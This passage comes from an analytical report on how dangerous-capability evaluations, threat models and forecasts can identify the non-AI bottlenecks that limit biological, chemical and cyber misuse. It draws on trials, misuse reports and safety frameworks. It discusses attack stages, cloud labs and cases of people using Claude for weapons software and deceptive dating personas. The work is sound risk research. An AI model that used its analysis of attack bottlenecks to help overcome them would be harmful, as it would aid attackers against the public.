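Coordinated personas might do better by making an opinion look popular, even if no single account had many followers. They would still need real people to come across the discussion, a journalist to mistake it for genuine interest, or a platform's ranking system to count it as such. In 2026, a Chinese-linked campaign tried to amplify existing worries about data centres, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity.

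These cases are a biased sample, because OpenAI can report only operations that used its models and that it detected. A persona that quietly built a large, loyal audience would be less likely to appear in its reports. Longer relationships might also make personas more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues expect chatbots to gain influence as users come to trust them, but they tested only single conversations. They note that maintaining long relationships would also be expensive.

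## How threat models and evaluations can find bottlenecks

Most dangerous-capability evaluations test a model's knowledge, or what people can do with the model, in a setting that supplies the other things needed to cause harm. They therefore can't measure how hard those things are to get. For example, an experiment that pays people to talk to a chatbot can't measure how hard it would be to get their attention without paying them.

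The most common kind of evaluation is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks that any model can take. A benchmark question about a failed experiment presupposes that somebody has a laboratory, has run the experiment and has noticed which result matters. Hong and colleagues add that experts often write these questions in technical language, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would answer a novice who describes the problem badly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues more broadly that capability scores often don't capture how attackers behave and where they use a model. Isolated tasks also leave out practical steps. For example, a model can write a convincing fake invoice in a test without anyone having to find an account to receive the money.

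### What the Active Site trial supplied

The Active Site trial was much more realistic than a benchmark, because its 153 novices did the laboratory work themselves. But the organisers gave them an equipped laboratory, an inventory to choose materials from and eight undisturbed weeks, and paid them by the hour. They also supplied ready-made DNA for the virus task, so a participant whose cloning had failed could still attempt it.

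The trial therefore could not measure how hard it is to get supplies, find a place to work or keep the work secret. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a working laboratory or carried out a whole project.

Other rules may have made the work harder than it would be outside the trial. Participants could not study the tasks at home, use the models between sessions or ask anyone for help, and their sessions totalled at most 156 hours. Because the trial made materials easy to get but restricted time and advice, its success rates are neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a determined novice could do.

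One of the organisers drew five lessons from the trial in an essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The first concerns timing, since a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The essay proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker benchmarks are good predictors. This schedule works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

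Second, staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), but it occupied four people for more than a year. Third, the trial tested only novices doing basic laboratory work. Experts designing something new are harder to recruit, and their success is harder to define. Fourth, a trial measures the model and its users together, so it may underestimate what people could do after more practice or with better tools. Finally, companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

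The third lesson matters most for finding bottlenecks, because bottlenecks depend on who is trying to cause harm. A state laboratory already has much of what Active Site supplied, so a trial in a stocked laboratory is closer to a state laboratory's situation than to a lone novice's. But a trial meant to represent a state laboratory should use trained staff as participants.

Even an ideal test would give participants some of what a real attacker would have to obtain. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could in principle run. For biological weapons, the ideal experiment would give determined non-experts basic equipment and an AI system, and compare them with a group that had no AI. Since nobody could run that safely, a real limit eval would use harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Karnofsky assumes that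 some biological weapons can be made without materials that are particularly hard to obtain, but the experiment would not test this.

Cheaper tests can stand in for a limit eval as long as models fail them. If a model can't answer basic questions about a task, it probably can't guide a beginner through it. Passing is much less informative, because the beginner may still lack something else that the task requires. According to METR, models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks that companies once relied on to help rule out danger.

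### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

A better approach is to look for the bottlenecks first and then design tests around them. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to be expensive. Their framework tracks the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

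To fill the basket, the researchers examined more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of major incidents. They chose seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malicious software
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic
- interception of other people's communications
- SQL injection, which targets a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants harmful code in a web page
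- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about

Next, the researchers looked for the costly stages. They used incident data from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would cost to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. For each stage, the experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses for a Google security specialist of average skill working without AI. The researchers converted the work into money using a salary of $500,000, and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

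| Stage of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Preparing the tools (weaponization) | 9 |
| Studying the target (reconnaissance) | 7 |
| Achieving the goal, such as copying data | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 4 |
| Controlling the affected computers remotely | 3 |
| Installing the software | 2 |

The cost estimates are rough. For the stage of achieving the goal, the average was $525,000 with the SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it.

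The third step was to find tests of the skills that the costly stages require. The researchers took 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, in which a model has to break into a test system or avoid detection. Finally, they ran the tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Many of its failures came from simple errors in typing commands.

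That score is now out of date. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a later Google model that crossed an early-warning threshold in tests that drew on this benchmark. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached Google's alert threshold, though not the critical level above it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out "Critical" ability in its coming model Astra. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* reports that models are starting to score too high on many established tests for the tests to distinguish them. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, now tests models on real systems with their defences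 left in place. These tests are too different to show how many times better models became between 2025 and 2026, but the models have clearly improved a great deal.

### Stages that the framework leaves out

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose attacks partly by their "Likelihood to Benefit from AI", and concentrated on stages "historically bottlenecked by human ingenuity, time, or specialized skills". This focus suits their aim of showing defenders where AI will change attacks first, but it leaves out the bottlenecks that AI can't relieve, which are the ones most likely to limit total harm. The 12,000 cases have the same bias, because people have little reason to ask an AI system for something it can't give them.

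For phishing, for example, the framework lists three bottlenecks: learning about the target, preparing the malicious message and delivering it. The list omits getting the stolen money out, although a shortage of money mules once left thieves with far more bank passwords than they could use. The framework's model of an attack ends when the attacker copies the data or does the damage.

Measuring bottlenecks by cost also misses some of them. Waiting adds nothing to the total, because two weeks of work costs the same whether it is done without a break or spread over a year. The total includes equipment, which can be priced, but leaves out a software maintainer's trust. A low-cost step that fails 98 times in 100 might also fall below the 10% threshold. The thirteen case studies are all notable attacks, most of which succeeded, so they can show what successful attackers had to spend but reveal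 little about what stopped the attackers who failed.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises companies to look for bottlenecks where AI could give meaningful uplift. A complete threat model would also list the stages where AI is unlikely to help and estimate how many attempts fail there. Model evaluations can't measure this, so the estimate has to come from other evidence.

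### Histories and prices

Case histories can cover a pathway from beginning to end. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley urges analysts to ask which stage a technology speeds up, whether the benefit extends beyond that stage, what new complications it brings and what expertise it requires. Tests of a single stage can't show whether the benefit extends beyond it.

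Histories also show difficulties that arise between stages. Export controls, for example, force a secret weapons programme to buy equipment from whichever suppliers it can. If the equipment doesn't fit together, the programme has to do more experiments before it can use it. The threat of an inspection can also make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its stock. An evaluation removes both problems if it supplies matching equipment in an authorised laboratory.

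There are few case histories, and each outcome has many possible causes. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had the wrong strain, the wrong expertise and an erratic leader, and nobody can rerun it with only one of these changed. Histories also describe old technology. They are much more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how large an effect AI will have.

Market prices can point to a bottleneck even when nobody has observed the crime, as the low asking prices for stolen bank passwords did. But some scarce inputs, such as a maintainer's trust built up over two years, have no market price.

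### What banned accounts reveal

Records of misuse show what people have tried to do with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

| Use of Claude | Accounts | Share of 832 |
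|---|---|---|
| Developing malicious software | 560 | 67% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 54 | 6.5% |

AI might be less useful inside a network, or few of these people may have broken into one. The two explanations imply different bottlenecks. If only 60 of the 832 had broken in, the 54 would be nearly all of them, and getting in would be the obstacle. The study doesn't report how many broke in.

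The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, as more people asked for help with live operations. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample doesn't represent all misuse.

Guru and colleagues calculate a risk score by adding ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They chose a sum because a product would fall to zero if any one factor were missing, and they wanted to notice people who had working malicious software but no known victim. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but the score shouldn't be read as a chance of success. A missing necessary input reduces the chance of harm to zero, yet someone can still score highly with no way to profit from an attack.

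### Asking experts for numbers

A quantitative risk model can include steps that AI doesn't affect, if someone estimates them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine cyber models, for which experts estimate how the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Unlike Google DeepMind's selection, this rule drops the easy steps and keeps the hard ones.

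The work is still laborious. One model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, required 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts invited took part. The other eight models rely on estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware model, which has both kinds of estimate, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

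The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models, which seems to reflect non-informational bottlenecks. The simulated experts said that attackers lacked infrastructure and that more attempts would draw more police attention. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it comes from a language model's explanation of its own guesses. The nine models also leave out how defenders would respond.

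The Active Site trial allowed a rare check on human experts' predictions. Before the results were known, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. If well-informed people can be so wrong about three laboratory tasks, their estimates for a whole criminal pathway need wide margins of error.

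### Changing one input at a time

The most direct way to find a bottleneck is to make one input easier to get, hold the others fixed and see whether the outcome changes. Active Site did this with AI as the input. A fuller trial would have four groups: one with AI and a stocked workplace, one with only AI, one with only the workplace, and one with neither. If AI helped only the people who had the workplace, that would be good evidence that the lack of a workplace limits how much AI can help the others.

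However, each new group needs more participants, and Active Site was already too small with two groups to reliably detect a doubling in the odds of success. Secrecy is especially hard to include because participants know they have permission.

Researchers can sometimes test a gatekeeper directly. The spam researchers placed orders to find out which banks would take the payments, and Zakaria and colleagues tested real suppliers of synthetic DNA. Such tests measure whether a gatekeeper refuses, which a model evaluation would have to assume. They need careful authorisation, and the testers' requests may differ from those of an experienced criminal.

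### Materials, access and time in company frameworks

The largest AI companies add safeguards when a model reaches set capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. According to the definition quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered and this help "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Creating a threat requires materials and a workplace, but the definition doesn't specify who provides them or how long the work may take. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI does describe access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one.

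A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and use of software flaws. Both concern technical labour, and neither mentions payment channels, false identities or the time it takes to earn trust.

Under version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google first analyses the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then sets each threshold at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess". The analysis may include materials and access, but the threshold describes only the model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) accordingly describes its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category as one of "information risks". Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*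 (2026) is still built around capability levels.

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to follow the threat model more closely, according to its list of versions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company promises usage filters, access limits and security against theft once a model reaches its chemical and biological thresholds. These safeguards restrict the model, not the supply of materials. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for risk reports with external review, which could assess obstacles outside the model.

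It makes sense to define thresholds without counting outside obstacles, because an AI company can control its model but not the market for laboratory equipment, and because such thresholds trigger safeguards earlier. But reaching one is then a poor measure of how likely the harm is. The same capability also becomes more dangerous if the outside obstacles weaken, even though the model's score stays the same. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly treats risk as dependent on context, not as a fixed property of a capability.

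Thresholds could at least include their assumptions. Karnofsky's threshold for basic chemical and biological weapons specifies a person with a college education, moderate time and money, and no deep expertise. A reader can then ask whether such people could get the materials, and revise the assessment if the answer changes.

### Auditing the route to a new restaurant

Anyone can check a test for these gaps by listing everything the real pathway needs and marking what the test measures, supplies or omits. As a harmless example, suppose researchers want to know whether AI helps beginners open a restaurant. They could set an exam on running a restaurant, or give beginners a stocked kitchen for eight weeks and ask them to plan and cook a menu for judges.

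| Input | Examination | Kitchen trial |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of menus, prices and hygiene | Measures | Measures in part |
| Cooking skill | Omits | Measures |
| Equipment and ingredients | Omits | Supplies |
| Money and a lease | Omits | Supplies |
| Licences and inspections | Omits | Supplies, because the kitchen already has them |
| Months of waiting for approval | Omits | Omits |
| Reliable staff | Omits | Omits |
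| Customers | Omits | Supplies, because the judges have to eat |

An audit of a crime would need another row for secrecy.

Some invented numbers show what disappears from view. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, 50% of cooking well enough, 10% of getting the money and a lease, 80% of getting a licence and 50% of attracting enough customers. If AI raises the first chance to 90% and the second to 60%, the two settings give different results:

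| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the kitchen trial | 25% | 54% | 29 percentage points |
| A successful restaurant | 1% | 2.16% | 1.16 percentage points |

Success becomes 2.16 times as likely in both rows, so the trial gets the ratio right but greatly exaggerates the absolute gain. It also does not show that the main obstacle is a lack of money and a lease, even though providing them to everyone would raise success from 1% to 10% without any AI.

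Even the ratio from the trial may not hold in the real world. If AI also improved people's applications, so that 15% got the money and a lease instead of 10%, real success would become 3.24 times as likely, and the trial would understate the benefit. If the people who can get a lease are mostly experienced cooks, AI may add little for them, and the trial would overstate the benefit.

Testing the whole pathway at once would be impractical. At a 1% success rate, a group of 76 people, the size of Active Site's, would produce less than one successful restaurant on average. If approval took four months, an eight-week trial would end before any restaurant opened, even if AI doubled the number that eventually did. The researchers would do better to study the lease separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate of lease applications from 10% to 15%, they would need nearly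 700 applications in each group.

A trial of individuals can also miss a limit on how many people can succeed in total. Suppose only twenty premises suitable for a restaurant become available in a town each year, and all are leased. Applicants with AI might win most of the leases, and the trial would correctly show a large advantage for them. But they would be taking those leases from other applicants, and the town would still get at most twenty new restaurants. To find this limit, the researchers would have to count new restaurants across whole towns and compare towns where many applicants use AI with towns where few do.

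## Predicting when AI will erode a bottleneck

An input that is scarce today may be plentiful in a few years, so any list of bottlenecks goes out of date. *Erosion* is the weakening of a bottleneck, either because the scarce input gets cheaper or because people no longer need it. It can happen in at least six ways:

| How the bottleneck weakens | Documented example |
|---|---|
| Machines take over the step | Robots mixed and tested thousands of protein-making reactions designed by GPT-5 |
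| The surrounding work gets so cheap that one person can run many slow attempts together | One criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations in about a month |
| Other people supply the missing input, for pay or because someone deceives them | Americans hosted the work computers of North Koreans posing as American staff |
| Someone takes over an existing asset | The Shai-Hulud program published harmful software from developers' own trusted accounts |
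| An institution relaxes its check or moves it online | Governments hurried out pandemic benefits, and fraudsters claimed them in the names of invented people |
| Another route makes the step unnecessary | Extortionists take cryptocurrency, which they can receive without a bank's consent |

AI weakens the bottleneck in the first two rows. In the other four, helpers, thieves, officials or a different technology weaken it. That could happen even if AI stopped improving, so a forecaster who watches only AI models would miss it.

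Institutions can also strengthen a check. Card networks closed counterfeiters' accounts after brand owners complained, some open-source projects stopped accepting outside code, and DNA synthesis screening is moving from voluntary practice towards law. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the political momentum behind DNA screening partly to security concerns in both American parties and partly to past biosecurity incidents. If incidents prompt stricter checks, a bottleneck may weaken for a while and then recover.

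### Laboratories run by AI

In an *autonomous laboratory*, robots do the physical work and an AI system uses each set of results to choose the next experiment. A *cloud laboratory* is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely. These laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on skill and for owning equipment, so they are a good case for working out how to predict when AI will erode a bottleneck.

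OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a harmless test protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory's robots tested 29,527 different mixtures over six months. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another laboratory had reported in an earlier study. Differences between the two laboratories may explain part of the saving.

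OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and says autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. At about 20 hours per reaction, running the project's mixtures one at a time would have taken about 67 years, but the robots ran large numbers together. This removed only part of the bottleneck. GPT-5 received results in six rounds, which took about a month each on average, even though the reaction took less than a day.

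Ginkgo's staff still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and tested some solutions by hand. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improved two of the main ones themselves. Halfway through, they gave the model internet access and a copy of the earlier study. Because several things changed at once, the results don't show how much of the saving was due to GPT-5.

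AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, lets AI plan and run more of the work. Its developers described it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, according to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026). AI agents search the literature, choose materials, plan the experiment, write code for the instruments, and revise the plan based on the results. In one demonstration, AutoDNA took 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and read it back correctly.

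That is a demanding test of reliability. If every operation had to work and each worked 99.99% of the time, the whole run would succeed only about one time in three:

$$0.9999^{11{,}382} \approx 0.32$$

The hardware may have been more reliable than that, or the system may have recovered from some errors. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people also helped by building and configuring the laboratory, preparing and restocking its supplies, dealing with a few equipment failures and interpreting some results. The demonstrations covered only experiments on DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. They also didn't test whether novices could do more with the system than without it.

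Robots in other fields also still depend on people. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work stops and an alert goes to a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely. People also need to check the lab's results. A 2023 paper reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days, but the paper needed a correction after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

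AI will probably remove some of these bottlenecks sooner than others. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes setting up an experiment on a laboratory robot as "surprisingly slow", and presents an AI system that translates a scientist's goals into instructions for the machine. That difficulty is largely informational. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists others that are harder to solve with better text, including contamination, mixed-up samples and unnoticed failures. Better sensors and machines may solve these, but somebody has to build, buy and install them.

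### Who can use a cloud laboratory

Estimates of how many cloud laboratories exist depend on the definition. A podcast guest spoke of "dozens, maybe a hundred". The essay *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* replies that only a handful sell their services to outside scientists. RAND, a research institute, examined 15 in 2025, according to its *Terrorism Risk Management* page, but the essay argues that most of those are companies' internal systems.

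For now, becoming a customer is slow and expensive. The essay reports that one provider's contracts start above $250,000 a year. Staff work with each customer to adapt the experiment to the machines, and they ask what it is for. This conversation serves as an informal check on customers, but it happens partly because the technology is awkward to use. If AI makes experiments easier to set up, providers may need a deliberate check to replace it. The essay recommends that providers verify customers and screen both the genetic material and the planned experiment, and that laws or common standards make these checks universal.

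Laboratory automation therefore replaces one bottleneck with another. A customer may no longer need practical laboratory skills, but does need the consent of a company whose staff have them. The protection this gives will depend on the company's decisions as well as on what the robots can do.

Published assessments of cloud lab misuse are cautious. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) warn that a weapons programme that lacked equipment or wanted to hide its work might seek out such services, but they judge that the services would usually help with only certain steps. They recommend that governments give providers guidance on export controls, since newer companies often know little about their obligations. The essay on cloud laboratories does not count them among its main biological concerns at present, but still supports building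 safeguards early.

Both assessments appeared before the *Nature* paper on AutoDNA. Turner quotes James Zou's commentary on that system. Zou argues that preventing accidents and preventing misuse are different problems, and that someone should screen proposed experiments before they run. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, agrees that the laboratory would need a dedicated security plan, with human authorisation and the ability to pause an experiment.

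### Predictions of the Active Site trial

The best test of forecasting in this field comes from the Active Site trial, in which novices did worse than most forecasters had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute had collected predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for the core sequence. The numbers of people in brackets follow from the size of each group in the trial:

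| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% (6 people) | 16% (12) |
| Virology experts | 30% (23) | 40% (31) |
| All forecasters | 12% (9) | 27% (21) |
| Result | 6.6% (5) | 5.2% (4) |

The virology experts knew the work best, but their predictions were furthest from the result. They may have underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. But the groups were small, so their ranking by accuracy is uncertain.

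Superforecasters were nearly right about novices without AI but predicted three times as many successes with AI as occurred. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes in a group of 77 would have been only about 0.4%. Predictions of the relative gain are harder to judge, because the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate and the trial was too small to rule that out.

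By contrast, Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. A forecaster can therefore underestimate what a model will know and still overestimate what people will do with it.

Forecasters in the same survey also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

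They also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%. In their view, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only roughly double the risk. They may have believed that other bottlenecks would remain. But the definition also includes accidents at professional laboratories, and better-equipped novices would not make those more common.

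The forecasters' estimates were much closer together in the second survey. The trial may have settled some disagreements, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and people can converge without becoming more accurate.

### Why the newer models change the forecast

After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core sequence if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They did not have the November 2026 finding that newer models avoid several of the mistakes that misled people in the cloning task. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from this finding that uplift could be greater in future trials.

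The reanalysis implies that correcting the choice of materials and method could at best about double the number of people who succeed at cloning. In the AI group, 12 people succeeded at cloning, and four of them also completed the other two core tasks. If the additional people did so at the same rate, about 8 of the group's 77 members, or 11%, would complete all three tasks. By this rough calculation, fixing this one kind of mistake could be enough to reach the success rate that the median forecaster expected in 2030.

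This is an optimistic estimate of the effect of one improvement. Progress on the other tasks could push the rate higher. Active Site reports that only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, a step required to complete the sequence, so better cloning advice alone could not raise the overall rate above 18%. A repeat of the same size would not reliably detect an increase from 6.6% to 11%, so a real gain could again produce no significant difference.

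The trial's figure for novices without AI should stay useful for longer, because it depends mainly on people and teaching materials, which change more slowly than models. It may still shift as search engines and ordinary websites include more AI-written answers. METR considers this baseline one of the trial's main contributions, because specialists had disagreed widely about what novices could do.

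### Models, equipment and laws change at different speeds

A model can improve within months, and its developer can release the improvement to everyone at once. Equipment changes more slowly because somebody has to design, pay for and install it, often around instruments made for human hands. Sisson writes that the A-Lab's team early on had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

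Laws can take decades to change, then change suddenly. Twenty years passed between an American advisory board's recommendation to focus on DNA synthesis orders and the national policy of November 2026. A trend line would have been little help in predicting that date. A forecaster could instead track the obstacles that Mehta and Hopkins identify, including deadlock in Congress, the risk that companies will shape the rules in their own favour, and the difficulty of keeping rules current with technology.

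Other gatekeepers can move much faster than legislatures. Most counterfeiters' bank accounts disappeared within a month of a complaint, and a software maintainer can stop accepting outside code in a day. Gatekeepers can reverse such decisions just as quickly, for example when a company makes sign-up easier to attract customers.

Separate forecasts make these differences visible. Suppose that a bottleneck will erode by 2030 only if models become able to run the work, equipment becomes affordable, and providers do not tighten their checks. A forecaster might put the chances at 95%, 40% and 50%. If the three are independent, the chance of erosion is

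$$0.95 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.19$$

Someone who looked only at the models would be almost certain of erosion. But the three events are probably not independent, because capable models and cheap equipment would give governments a reason to act. If the chance that checks stay as they are falls to 30% once the other two events have happened, the chance of all three is about 11%. Competition between providers could have the opposite effect.

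### Which signs of erosion anyone measures

The cases suggest several indicators, and published sources propose others. RAND runs a Risk Index Observatory, a continuously updated platform for assessing how people could misuse biological AI tools. R&D World's *The self-driving lab* describes a scale that rates how autonomous a laboratory is at each stage of its work. A laboratory might reach level three for analysing data but only level one for generating hypotheses, which a single overall score would not show.

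| Indicator | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Misuse potential of biological AI tools | RAND's observatory, updated continuously |
| Time from publication of a software flaw to its known exploitation | Regular reports from VulnCheck |
| Changes in screening rules | Public laws and policies, but apparently no regular count of refused customers |
| Share of novices who fail at each laboratory step | One large trial, which Active Site intends to repeat |
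| Share of payments that fail at a bank | Occasional studies using test purchases |
| Price of the scarce input | Scattered figures, such as asking prices for stolen passwords and one reported cloud laboratory contract |
| Human helpers or decisions per operation | Court records and company reports on individual cases |
| Autonomy of laboratories, by stage | A published scale, but apparently no regular survey that uses it |

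Most regular measurements concern software or AI tools. Evidence about helpers, payments and prices comes mainly from individual cases and studies, many of them old. Some of these gaps could close. METR suggests a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models appear. The new American policy requires suppliers to report flagged DNA orders, which could produce a useful time series if the government published the totals.

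Even in a good series, a falling price can mean either that a scarce input has become more plentiful or that demand for it has dropped, and the price alone doesn't show which. Suppose that money mules start to accept 5% of each transfer instead of 10%. If they are handling more transfers, more people are probably willing to do the work, and the bottleneck is weakening. If they are handling fewer, thieves may have found another way to move money and need fewer mules.

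## Does a remaining bottleneck make the harm unlikely?

People who doubt that AI adds much to the risk of a serious harm often point to a bottleneck that AI has not removed. Their argument has four premises, in which X stands for the scarce input:

1. The harm requires X.
2. AI does not supply X.
3. Nothing else can replace X.
4. The people who want to cause the harm lack X and will go on lacking it.

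If all four are true, AI adds little to the risk. A better weapon design, for example, is useless to a group that can never get fissile material. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion may not hold if a premise is true only of most people or most attacks.

### Needing X, getting it and doing without it

The first premise fails if analysts have misidentified X. Many novices in the Active Site trial seemed to lack laboratory skill, but Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of their failure to bad AI advice. A defender of the argument can reply that physics dictates some requirements, such as fissile material for a nuclear weapon. Requirements that analysts have only inferred from past failures are less certain.

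The requirements also depend on the size of the harm. Aum Shinrikyo's plant for mass-producing sarin never worked as planned, but the group still killed people with sarin.

The second premise can be true but misleading, because AI can help people obtain things it can't supply. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find suppliers in several countries and write requests for goods with both civilian and military uses. Claude supplied none of the goods but did much of the clerical work of buying them. Anthropic says such activity is hard to detect because each request looks mundane. However, the manager already had an employer and customers, and the sellers still had to agree to sell.

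The third premise has to allow for hired help. The same report describes a Chinese company whose dating apps claimed to be fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps talked to at least 25,000 people. The personas could not make live video calls, which were only a small part of the work, so the company paid real people to make them, about one for every three personas. But it is much harder to find someone to help with a weapon than someone to make a video call, and hiring more people does not make a cell culture grow faster.

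### Some people already have X

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it has to be true of the few people who matter most. Suppose $n$ people want to cause a harm, a share $s$ of them have X, and AI raises the chance of success for those people from $p_0$ to $p_1$. If nobody without X can succeed, the expected number of extra successes is

$$\Delta = n\,s\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

Suppose 1,000 people want to cause the harm, but only 10 have X, the remaining bottleneck. If AI raises those 10 people's chance of success from 2% to 10%, the expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 1. The risk is five times as high, even though 99% of the people still lack X. A researcher who studied 50 of the 1,000 at random would have about a 60% chance of finding nobody with X, and would then conclude that AI made no difference.

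Four of the weapons cases in Anthropic's report fit this pattern. The people involved used Claude to write software for conventional weapons hardware that they already had and understood. One group, in northern Yemen, used it in place of human software engineers and test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. The group clearly had the hardware it needed, but Anthropic has no evidence that it ever fielded a working weapon.

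People who lack X today may also try harder to get it as AI improves, because X is worth more once the rest of a project is cheap and reliable. For example, a criminal who can use AI to write convincing messages in ten languages has more reason to pay for a money mule. AI can therefore undermine the fourth premise without supplying X.

### Five scientists and an uncertain purpose

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have supported weapons development. It could also have served medicine or public health. Anthropic could not determine the research's ultimate purpose, and writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

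These people had expertise or access to a laboratory. One application described access to high-containment facilities, and the records in another case suggested that the research group probably had the samples it needed. Some of the work had state support.

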